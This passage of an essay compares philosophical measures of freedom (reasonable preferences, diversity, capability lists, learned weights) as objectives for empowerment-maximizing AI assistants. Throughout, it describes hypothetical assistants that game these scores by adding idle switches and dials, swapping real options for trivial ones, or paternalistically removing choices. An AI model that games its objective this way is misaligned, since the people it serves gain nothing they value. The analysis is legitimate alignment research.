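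This gives the right answer in all three cases. No reasonable person prefers one setting of a dead switch to another, so the panel adds nothing. The red bus adds nothing to the blue bus, but the train does if some reasonable people would rather take the train. The rotten apple adds nothing to the good one.

However, the proposal contradicts the axiom that all one-item menus offer the same freedom. A good apple is a significant addition to a rotten one, so having both offers more freedom than having only the rotten one. A rotten apple is an insignificant addition to a good one, so having both offers the same freedom as having only the good one. The good apple alone must therefore offer more freedom than the rotten apple alone. Sen accepted this kind of conclusion, comparing someone who may only hop home on one leg with someone who may only walk. When Ferreira and colleagues described two patients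 who could each use only one hospital, one clearly better than the other, 55% of respondents said that the two had equal freedom of choice and 42% said that the patient with the better hospital had more.

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, turned the idea of reasonable preferences into rules for ranking any two menus. One rule counts the options in each menu that are best, or tie for best, under at least one reasonable ordering. Ties can inflate this count. If everyone is indifferent between the settings of the switch panel, all 1,048,576 tie for best and are counted. Excluding orderings with ties would not help if the designer replaced each tie with strict orderings that broke it in every possible way, because each setting would then come first in at least one of them.

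The same rule can also favour terrible options. If reasonable people disagree about whether a brown apple is worse than a mouldy one, a menu of those two scores 2, while a menu of one good apple scores 1. Another of Pattanaik and Xu's rules corrects this by first removing any option that every reasonable person ranks below something in the other menu. The menu with the good apple then scores 1 and the other scores 0.

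But comparisons of this kind can go in a circle. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, shows this for a closely related rule. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether to live in the city or by the sea, and about which flat is best in either place, but all prefer a certain seaside house to any of three damp seaside flats. Two city flats beat the house by 2 to 1. The three damp flats beat the two city flats by 3 to 2. The house beats the damp flats by 1 to 0, because nobody would choose a damp flat if the house were available. An assistant could move someone from the house to the city flats, then to the damp flats and back to the house, and record a gain in freedom each time. The corrected rule of Pattanaik and Xu gives the same three results.

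Foster avoids the circle by scoring each menu separately. The score is the number of options, on a list of everything conceivable, that the menu makes unnecessary. An option is unnecessary if the menu contains something at least as good under every reasonable ordering. The house scores 4, because it makes itself and the three damp flats unnecessary. The damp flats score 3 and the city flats score 2. This method also handles the switches, the second bus and the rotten apples correctly. But the score depends on the list. If a designer added 100 more damp seaside flats to it, the house would score 104 without being any better.

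### Who counts as reasonable

Foster also shows that if the set of orderings contains only one, only the best option in each menu matters, as in standard economics, and if it contains every logically possible ordering, the method reduces to counting options. A designer can therefore get either result, or many in between, by choosing which preferences to include.

Puppe and Xu describe several ways to choose the set. It could contain the points of view from which one person might judge the options. This fits the individual well, but it leaves out wishes the person has never considered, such as leaving their home town. It could instead contain the preferences of everyone in the person's society, which a survey could discover. In a large society, though, almost any option will appeal to somebody. Each collector who wanted a different pattern of switches would add one option to the prisoner's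 score, and a million such collectors would make nearly all the panel's patterns count again.

The set could also contain every preference that a reasonable person might have, which is the interpretation Pattanaik and Xu favour. This excludes the collectors, but it can also exclude many other people's preferences. In one version of Foster's story about Jill, the graduate who wants to be a civil engineer, her society removes engineering from her options because it considers the job inappropriate for women. If the same society decided which preferences were reasonable, it might decide that no reasonable woman would want to be an engineer. Jill's loss would then have no effect on her score.

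Sugden (1998), in *The Metric of Opportunity*, refers to the preferences a person might have had in the relevant circumstances. Jill's score could then include engineering even if her upbringing had kept her from wanting it. But somebody would have to decide how different she might have been, because the score could also include the panel if she might have been raised by switch collectors and wanted it.

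Any such list also leaves out wishes that nobody has had yet. A list of reasonable preferences drawn up in 1950 would have given no weight to being able to publish a video from home. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, Sugden (2010) argues that liberals should value the open-endedness of opportunity, which measuring the contents of a menu misses.

### Measuring variety directly

A measure based on several preferences can reward variety without defining it. Foster's example is Kamala, who likes films with dancing on some nights and films with fights on others. Her two orderings of four films are exact opposites, so they disagree about every pair. But on either kind of night, a menu with the film that has the most dancing and the film that has the most fighting suits her better than a menu with the two films in between.

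Diversity measures start from the features of the options instead of from anyone's preferences. In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed building up the diversity of a collection from the distances between its members. If S is a collection and d(x, S) is the distance from x to the nearest member of S, its diversity is

V(S) = max [V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)], with the maximum over the members x of S.

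Suppose a single vehicle has a diversity of 0, the two buses are 1 unit apart, and the train is 6 units from either. The two buses together have a diversity of 1, the train and one bus have 6, and all three have 7. The second bus therefore adds 1 and the train adds 6, which seems right. Weitzman wanted to decide which species to conserve, and biologists can measure genetic distances between species, but there is no comparable way to measure the distance between a train and a bus.

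Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity*, published in 2002, makes the source of such distances explicit. Each option has certain attributes, and each attribute has a weight. The diversity of a menu is the sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one option in it has:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), with the sum over every attribute A that some option in S has.

An attribute that several options share counts only once, so a similar option adds only its new attributes. The table applies this to a green train, a red bus and a blue bus, using three sets of attributes. All three columns count each colour as an attribute, and the first two also include travelling by rail and travelling by road. The last column replaces these two with leaving before nine, which the train and the red bus do, and leaving after nine, which the blue bus does.

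| Menu | Rail and road 5 each, colours 1 each | Rail and road 1 each, colours 5 each | Departure times 5 each, colours 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Red bus and blue bus | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Train and red bus | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| All three | 13 | 17 | 13 |

With the first set of weights, the two buses are hardly more diverse than one. With the second set, they are almost as diverse as the train and a bus, so the result is close to simply counting the options. In the last column, the two buses are far more diverse than the train and the red bus. That ranking would suit someone who often oversleeps but not someone who gets sick on buses. The formula is the same in every column, so the choice and weights of the attributes determine the result.

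The same choice determines how much the switch panel is worth. If each of its 1,048,576 patterns is an attribute with a weight of 1, the panel adds 1,048,575 points, since a prisoner without it would still have one pattern. If the attributes are the up and down positions of each switch, the panel adds only 20 points, which is still more than the 6 that the train adds to the two buses in the first column. The panel is worth less than the train only if the designer gives each switch position a weight below 0.3.

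Terrible options can add even more to a diversity score, because they tend to be very different from good ones. Suppose being fresh and being rotten have a weight of 5 each, and each variety of apple has a weight of 1. A fresh Cox and a fresh Gala score 7, while a fresh Cox and a rotten Cox score 11. An assistant that maximized diversity would replace the second good apple with a rotten one.

A designer could combine the two approaches. Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule that counts only options that a reasonable person might choose and that are not similar to one another. This excludes both the rotten apple and the second bus. The designer then has to judge both which options are reasonable and which are similar.

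Asking the public for those judgements would not necessarily stop near-identical options from counting as extra freedom. In the hospital survey, 73% of respondents said that a patient with two similar hospitals would have more freedom with a third, almost identical one, and 52% said the plan would be better overall. When the third hospital was clearly different, the figures were 75% and 60%. Respondents may have thought a spare hospital was useful in case the others were full. 55% said that adding a very bad hospital to two good ones increased freedom, but only 25% thought it improved the plan, and 28% thought it made the plan worse.

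### Lists of central capabilities

Neither reasonableness nor variety directly measures how much an option matters. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, proposed a list of ten things every person should be able to have or do: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, including planning one's own life; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

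Nussbaum's list protects people's ability to do things, whether or not they choose to do them. Someone who fasts with a full larder still has the capability to be well nourished, unlike someone who starves for lack of food. The list also accounts for Taylor's comparison of worship and traffic lights, since it covers religious practice, while waiting at a red light hardly affects anyone's ability to travel. Idle switches fall under none of the ten headings, except perhaps play. A second bus adds nothing for someone who can already get around, and a rotten apple does nothing for anyone's health.

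But a list of capabilities does not specify what an assistant should maximize. Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring everyone above a threshold in all ten areas, and that plenty of one capability cannot make up for a lack of another. If a designer scored the number of areas above the threshold, an assistant might bring a person up to the minimum in nine and give up on the hardest one. Scoring only the person's worst area would prevent that, but it can leave the assistant with no reason to help in the others. If someone with an incurable illness can never rise above 2 out of 10 for bodily health, their score stays at 2 whether or not the assistant helps them see their friends. And an assistant that only has to get people over the thresholds has no reason to offer them anything more, such as a voyage or the time to write a novel.

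Sen refused to draw up one definitive list of capabilities. He thought the choice should depend on the purpose and on public discussion, and that a list a theorist fixes in advance leaves no room for what people might learn from that discussion. He pointed out that when India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic schooling and health, but the internet later made communication much more important. He did not object to lists for particular purposes. As Foster notes, Sen contributed to the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries by health, education and income.

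A list for an AI system differs from one for a statistical report because the system acts on it every day. A government can read the index and still build a concert hall, but an assistant that maximized the index would have no reason to help anyone build one unless the hall improved health, education or income. Public discussion could correct the list, but perhaps only after the assistant had acted on the old one for years.

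Alex John London and Hoda Heidari applied the capability approach to AI in 2024. In their framework, an AI system meaningfully benefits people when it makes them better able to advance their life plans and well-being while upholding their fundamental rights. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. If an assistant tried to protect the future options of the woman with €64,000 by talking her out of her voyage, it would probably count as paternalistic, even though her empowerment would be higher.

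Heitzig and Potham object that this approach requires an AI system to deeply understand what things mean, and that the necessary list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. They therefore rely mostly on the structure of the world, such as which states a person can reach. The first objection is weaker, because they accept that systems based on language models already understand social norms, and such a system can presumably tell a chapel from a switch panel. The list is still hard to compile, but so is the set of goals that their own measure needs.

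### Learning the weights from people

A designer who doesn't want to choose the weights could try to learn them. In a 1995 proposal that Foster describes, the economist Kenneth Arrow assigned a probability to each preference a person might turn out to have and valued a menu by the expected utility of its best option. This is Kreps's formula with known probabilities. Foster shows that Arrow's measure reduces to counting options if every logically possible ordering is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it ranks at least as high as, so the measure improves on counting only if somebody supplies better probabilities.

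The middle course that Heitzig and Potham mention, weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it, applies a similar idea to their own measure:

I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ.

As before, C(s, g) is how reliably the person can attain goal g from state s, and ζ sets how strongly the measure favours goals the person can attain reliably. The new term p(g) is the probability of goal g, which can change as the system learns.

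Weighting options by the probability that a person wants them helps with duplicates, because variants of the same goal have to share its probability. In the list with 31 television channels and one religion, banning the religion lowered a person's score by only 0.05 bits. If there is a 10% chance that the person wants to practise the religion, the ban lowers the score by 0.15 bits, however many channels the list contains. Idle switches and rotten apples get almost no weight if almost nobody wants them.

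The probabilities could come from data about people in general. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set of possible goals from what large language models have learned about human goals, which would make data about each individual unnecessary. Taking the weights from the same source would be riskier, because how much people write about a goal is a poor guide to its importance. For example, most people can leave their home whenever they like, and they seldom write that they want to. Data on behaviour have a similar bias. People drive every day and worship once a week, so weights based on frequency would again rank traffic lights above worship.

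Weights for a whole population also favour common wishes over rare ones. Suppose 1% of a town's residents want to use its only chapel and 2% want a golf course. An assistant with these weights would demolish the chapel to make room for the course. Both figures may be correct, but the assistant has treated the number of people who want something as a measure of how much it matters.

The system could instead infer the weights by watching the individual. Suppose a person wants to enter either room A or room B, and the system starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Each step the person takes has a 90% chance of being towards the room they want. After three steps towards A, the odds that they want A are 729 to 1 (9³). Locking room B would have lowered their score by 1 bit at the start, but now lowers it by only 0.002 bits. The system has become an ordinary assistant that works out what someone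 wants and ignores their other options.

Heitzig and Potham note that a designer could adjust how fast the system learns and forgets to choose a point between pure empowerment and pure assistance. If the system moves its probabilities a tenth of the way back to 50% after every step, the probability of B settles at about 5.6%, and locking room B lowers the score by about 0.08 bits. The rate of forgetting therefore determines how much the assistant will do to keep a room available to someone who seems to have lost interest in it.

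Learning also brings back the errors that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham avoided relying on people's actual goals because goals change and the same behaviour can fit different goals. Someone who moves towards A may want A, may want B but have misread the signs, or may be a wheelchair user who wants B but can't get up the stairs to it. Unless the system's model of behaviour includes the stairs, it will conclude that the wheelchair user doesn't care about B, and it will have little reason to build a ramp.

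Trivial options can regain weight if a system treats behaviour as evidence of goals. With nothing else to do in the cell, the prisoner may flip the twenty switches all day. The system will then give more and more weight to goals about switches, and it may install another panel. Adaptive preferences make this worse, since a prisoner who has given up hope of release may sincerely say that they want the new panel.

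### Choosing who decides

None of the four approaches removes all the degenerate optima, and each gives the decisive judgement to somebody different.

| Approach | Idle switches | Second bus | Rotten apple | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable preferences | Ignored, if ties do not count | Ignored, if no reasonable person minds the colour | Ignored | Whoever decides which preferences are reasonable |
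| Diversity | Counted, unless their attributes have no weight | Adds only the weight of its colour | Counted, often heavily | The designer who chooses and weights the attributes |
| Capability list | Ignored, unless they count as play | Ignored for anyone who can already get around | Ignored | A theorist for Nussbaum, the public for Sen |
| Learned weights | Ignored, unless people use them for lack of anything else | Counted as far as people seem to care about colour | Almost ignored | The public or the user, through the designer's model of their behaviour |

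An assistant cannot change a published capability list by influencing the person it serves, but the list may be out of date or may never have suited that person. Learned weights can follow the person's changing wishes, but an assistant that helps to shape those wishes also shapes its own objective.

A designer could combine the two by giving every item on a public list a minimum weight that learning cannot reduce. If religious practice had a minimum weight of 5%, the town's assistant would keep the chapel, because the golf course has a weight of only 2%. A minimum below 2% would not save the chapel, and a town that disliked the chapel's congregation might vote to leave religious practice off the list.

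## Whether a measure can avoid judging what matters

A town that votes on a list of protected options has decided what matters. Empowerment was attractive as a measure because nobody would have to make that decision. But the measures fail in much the same way in the cases of the lamp behind the shut door, the prisoner's twenty switches and the city flats full of near-duplicates. This suggests a general argument that somebody always has to decide what matters. The argument is reconstructed from such cases, not quoted from any one author.

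### The argument in a world with two variables

It has three premises:

- Neutrality: the score depends on how many outcomes or goals a person can attain and how reliably, not on which ones.
- Growth: the score rises whenever the person gains another distinguishable outcome that they can reliably attain, and loses none.
- Idle variables: the state description contains variables that nobody cares about, and the system can add more of them or give them more settings.

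The conclusion is that the system can keep raising the score while nothing anyone cares about improves.

Suppose a measure counts two variables. One records which of four towns a person lives in, and the person can move to any of them. The other records the position of a dial that controls nothing. Each new position on the dial raises the score but leaves the choice of towns unchanged. So if a measure grows with the number of states a person can reach, and counts idle variables like the dial, it can be raised without giving the person anything that matters.

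Neutrality makes things worse because it lets idle options replace real ones. If the assistant closes three of the four towns and gives the dial five positions, the person can attain five outcomes instead of four. These score the same as five towns by neutrality, and five towns score higher than four by growth, so the score rises.

| Towns open | Dial positions | Attainable outcomes | Empowerment | Average attainable utility |
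|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 12 bits | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

The scores in the last column assume independent random goals and can never exceed 1. A score can rise without limit only if it has a further property, such as Heitzig and Potham's axiom that power adds up across independent parts of life. But the swap works even when the score is capped, because a dial with enough positions makes up for the score lost by closing all but one town, however many towns there are.

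Effective empowerment doesn't satisfy growth, but an assistant could still raise it by getting the person to fiddle with the dial.

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, reached a similar view about measures of an AI system's side effects. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure probably could not be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah. For example, a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The splash is the same whatever the water, but somebody may mind a great deal if the water was special in some way, and perhaps nobody will if it was ordinary. Krakovna suggested that preferences could enter through the weights on the options, which would make the measure no longer value-agnostic, or through the representation of the world, which can leave out irrelevant variables.

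### Unequal weights

Giving idle options small weights doesn't solve the problem. If each open town adds 1 to the score and each dial position adds 0.01, 301 positions add 3.01 and outweigh the loss of three towns. The designer has to give the dial no weight or make all its positions share a fixed total weight.

Writing a capability list such as Nussbaum's requires judging what is important and, to some extent, what is good, while specifying a set of reasonable preferences requires judging only what people might want. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden proposes measuring people's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, instead of the preferences they actually have, which are often unstable. He also holds that desires are not open to rational criticism. But somebody could want the dial at position 17, and if every conceivable desire counts equally, that one counts too. To exclude it,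 a designer has to judge which desires are worth providing for.

### Enough instead of more

An assistant can't keep raising the score by adding options if the score stops rising once a person has enough. Suppose the score is the number of attainable outcomes, up to a maximum of four. As long as all four towns are certain to stay open to a person, the assistant gains nothing by adding positions to a dial. But someone with one town and a four-position dial also gets the maximum score, because idle options count toward it.

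Uncertainty also brings back a reason to add dial positions. If each town has an independent 10% chance of closing next year, there is a 66% chance that all four stay open. With a four-position dial, the person meets the threshold as long as any one town stays open, and the chance of that is 99.99%. An assistant that maximizes the chance of meeting the threshold therefore installs the dial.

Whoever sets the threshold judges how much choice is enough. This is a judgement about what matters, though not about what people should choose. Separate thresholds for towns and dials would prevent the swap, but they would give up neutrality, because somebody would have to decide that towns deserve their own threshold.

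### Keeping what people have

An assistant could instead pursue some other task on condition that people's power doesn't fall. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rule of this kind. If P₀ is people's total power now and Pₜ is their power t steps after the next state, the robot may take an action only if

E[Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ)] ≤ 2^(−ηP₀)/(1 − γᵣ).

The quantity 2^(−ηP) is large when people have little power. The left side sums it over the future, discounting later steps, and the right side is what that sum would be if power stayed at today's level forever.

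This prevents an overall decline in the person's power, but it allows the robot to swap three towns for a five-position dial, since that raises the person's power from 2 bits to 2.32. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint may be impossible to meet. If someone's power will fall with age whatever the robot does, the rule can forbid every action, including doing nothing.

Checking each option separately, as relative reachability does, stops the swap. But an assistant that keeps every option open may interfere when people make choices that close some off. Krakovna's example in the AXRP interview is a person about to eat a sandwich. Once the person eats it, nobody can do anything else with it, so an assistant rewarded for keeping states reachable has a reason to take it away. The baseline in relative reachability removes that reason, because the person would also eat the sandwich if the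 assistant did nothing.

Doing nothing is easy to define in a grid world but much harder to define elsewhere. If an assistant already runs a hospital's ventilators, somebody has to decide whether "nothing" means leaving them on or letting them stop. A measure that only preserves what people have, or would have without the assistant, needs no theory of the good life, but it treats that starting point as acceptable even when the person is a prisoner.

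### A description that nobody has to choose

A designer could avoid these decisions if there were one correct way to describe the world. Ian Carter's measure of freedom takes its description from physics, weighting actions by the space and time they take up. Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, asked "why privilege physics?" and pointed out that a biologist or an artist would measure change differently.

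Carter (2015), in *Value-freeness and Value-neutrality in the Analysis of Political Concepts*, separates three ideas that this objection treats as one. Carter (2021) explains them in *Grounding Equal Freedom*. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms, value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't imply that one ethical position is better than others, and value-independent if people can justify the definition without ethical reasons. Carter wants a value-free measure of freedom but accepts that the reasons for choosing it may be ethical. A physical description can therefore be principled without containing any judgement about which actions are good.

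Garnett thinks Carter's reply partly misses Sugden's point. Sugden argues that respect for originality requires neutrality even about values nobody has thought of yet, and that no measure could be that neutral. But Garnett agrees with Carter that we can use our reasons for valuing opportunity to work out which measure best suits those reasons.

This answers the objection that the choice of physics is arbitrary, but an assistant could still exploit that choice. Carter's measure isn't label-neutral, but its weights depend only on physical extent. An assistant could connect the dial to machinery that moves a thousand tonnes of sand around an empty desert, and the measure would count that for more than a person's move to another town. Carter designed the measure to compare people and societies, and they don't build such machines to raise their scores.

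Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give a reason to doubt that science will supply the right description. They argue that even whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, and what counts as a meaningful goal. In one of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick someone is holding may be part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing. Calculating empowerment also requires deciding where the person ends, because the calculation has to separate a person's actions from their effects.

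*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective instead of the system itself. That is unwelcome to anyone who wants an objective test, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Even if the person in the two-variable world is objectively an agent, it doesn't follow that the dial's positions are different outcomes in any sense that matters.

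Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide. A description chosen to predict people's behaviour would probably omit a dial that nobody touches, but it would include one that a bored prisoner turns all day. This method would therefore infer what people might want from what they do, and it would have the same weaknesses as learned weights.

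### Neutral between ways of life

The three premises show that a measure needs some judgement about what matters, but that judgement need not favour one way of life over another. Garnett treats neutrality as relative to a range of disputes. Liberals want a neutral state because its judgements may be mistaken, because everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living, and because it is wrong to coerce people for reasons they reasonably reject. These reasons don't require neutrality about everything. A monk and a banker disagree about how to live, but neither needs the dial, so a designer who leaves it out makes a value judgement without siding with either.

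Judgements of variety can also be neutral in this limited sense. Garnett compares a choice between contraceptives from two different packets with a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion. People who disagree bitterly about abortion can still agree that the first choice offers less variety.

A designer may judge what matters without noticing. Suppose a state description records how many days off people have each week but not which days. An assistant could then move everyone's day off from Saturday to Tuesday without changing the score. The designer may have left out the day as an unimportant detail, but it matters to people who keep a Saturday sabbath.

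Garnett keeps a plain count of options alongside variety and importance, and the count is a sensible safeguard when comparing two laws. But if it were used to guide an assistant, it would need a cap, because the assistant could raise it indefinitely by adding positions to a dial.

An assistant that maximizes freedom can't be completely independent of values. Carter describes a disagreement between John Rawls and Hillel Steiner about whether a theory of justice can do without any claim about what is good for people. Rawls relies on a thin theory of the good, in which it is better to have more of certain all-purpose goods. Steiner considers this a cop-out. Carter replies that Steiner's position works only if the total amount of freedom can never change. If it can change, then without the claim that more freedom is better, very little freedom for everyone would be as just as a great deal for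 everyone. An assistant that maximizes empowerment already assumes that more freedom is better.

### Leaving the judgement to the people affected

The people who live with an assistant, rather than its designer, could decide which variables count. A designer may not know about the sabbath, for example. Sugden goes further, with an account of opportunity that doesn't require anyone to list the options. He treats people as responsible agents, whether or not their choices are rational. An assistant built along these lines might give people money and tools and let them decide how to use them.

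Christian Schubert objected that some people want to develop themselves by restricting their own future opportunities. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that responsible agents can do this, and that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests. Even if such wishes are rare, an assistant that maximizes opportunity would have a reason to oppose each one.

People in the two-variable world can say that the dial doesn't matter, but new variables are a harder problem. A realistic model might contain millions of variables, and the assistant can create more after everyone has voted, so it needs a rule for variables that nobody has discussed. If they count until someone objects, the assistant can add dials faster than people can reject them. If they don't count until someone asks for them, the assistant may destroy a possibility before anyone has found a use for it. The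 second rule would have the bias "against individuality and originality" that Sugden describes in a passage Garnett quotes.

An assistant could give no credit for adding variables that people haven't discussed, but still count their loss. It would then have no reason to install dials, and some reason to protect possibilities that people haven't discovered yet. But nearly everything it did would destroy some possibility, even if only a particular arrangement of leaves on a lawn, so someone would have to decide how much such losses matter.

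### Asking a smaller question

Some supporters of choice maximization hope to "un-ask" the question of human values by building a system that helps people reach many different outcomes without taking a position on which are good. They worry that an AI that interprets what people want may become paternalistic, or may fix today's values in place for a very long time. They acknowledge a paradox, since protecting meaningful choice seems to require some view about which choices are meaningful.

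A person's measured empowerment depends on what the state description distinguishes. Someone who can take an apple or leave it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the description distinguishes slices, cutting the apple into eight lets them take any selection of slices, which gives 2⁸ = 256 outcomes, or 8 bits. If it records only whole apples, cutting the apple lowers their empowerment to zero. An assistant that maximizes empowerment can't decide whether to cut the apple until someone has chosen a description.

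Deciding what matters for such a measure is a smaller question than what makes a good life. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna called research on side effects "minimalistic value alignment". A rule against needless impact may be easier to capture than everything people want, and it could prevent catastrophes even if the system doesn't do exactly what people want. Krakovna was unsure whether adding human preferences to such a rule would be easier than learning values in general, but thought that keeping the rule as a separate part of the objective might make it easier to inspect.

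A thin judgement can still contain mistakes, and a strong optimizer may be able to exploit a single one. If a designer decides whether each of 1,000 variables is idle, with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake. If the mistake is to count an idle variable that the assistant can multiply, a maximizer may put all its effort into that variable. I think a thin judgement is still safer than a full theory of the good, because people can check it more easily and it takes sides on fewer questions. But a measure based on one needs a limit on how much any one variable can add to the score, and separate protection for the options people already have.

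The repairs address different failures, but they all rely on a judgement about what matters, even if only in choosing how to describe the state.

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves | Where the judgement lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting chance variation | Credit for noise | Idle switches and hypersensitivity | The state description |
| Counting only foreseeable outcomes | Options nobody can understand | Trivial options that people understand | How much of an outcome a person must foresee |
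| Changing the horizon or discount rate | Some short-sighted advice | Options that people never get to use | How much present freedom to give up for later freedom |
| Adding a task or goal | The reason to hover instead of landing, if the task has enough weight | Harm to anything the task omits | The task and its weight |
| Averaging over possible tastes | Options that nobody would ever choose | Mistakes in the list of tastes | Which tastes are possible, and which options share a value |
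| Comparing with a fixed neutral level | Credit for making the alternative worse | Dependence on a vigilant person | What counts as worse than neutral |
| Protecting character or requiring consent | Crude changes to the person | Gradual change and selective persuasion | Which traits and kinds of influence are acceptable |
| Counting goals a fallible person can reach | Overlong menus and unlabelled buttons | Idle goals split into many easy choices | The goal set, the behaviour model and the parameters |
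| Weighting options | Idle options, if their weight is zero | Wishes that nobody has had yet | What is important, or what people might want |
| Setting a threshold | Endless growth, if the outcome is certain | Quotas filled with idle options | How much choice is enough |
| Preserving each option | Swaps of real options for idle ones | Bad starting positions | The baseline, and which losses matter |
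| Leaving variables out of the description | Known idle variables | New idle variables, and mistaken omissions | Which differences between situations count |
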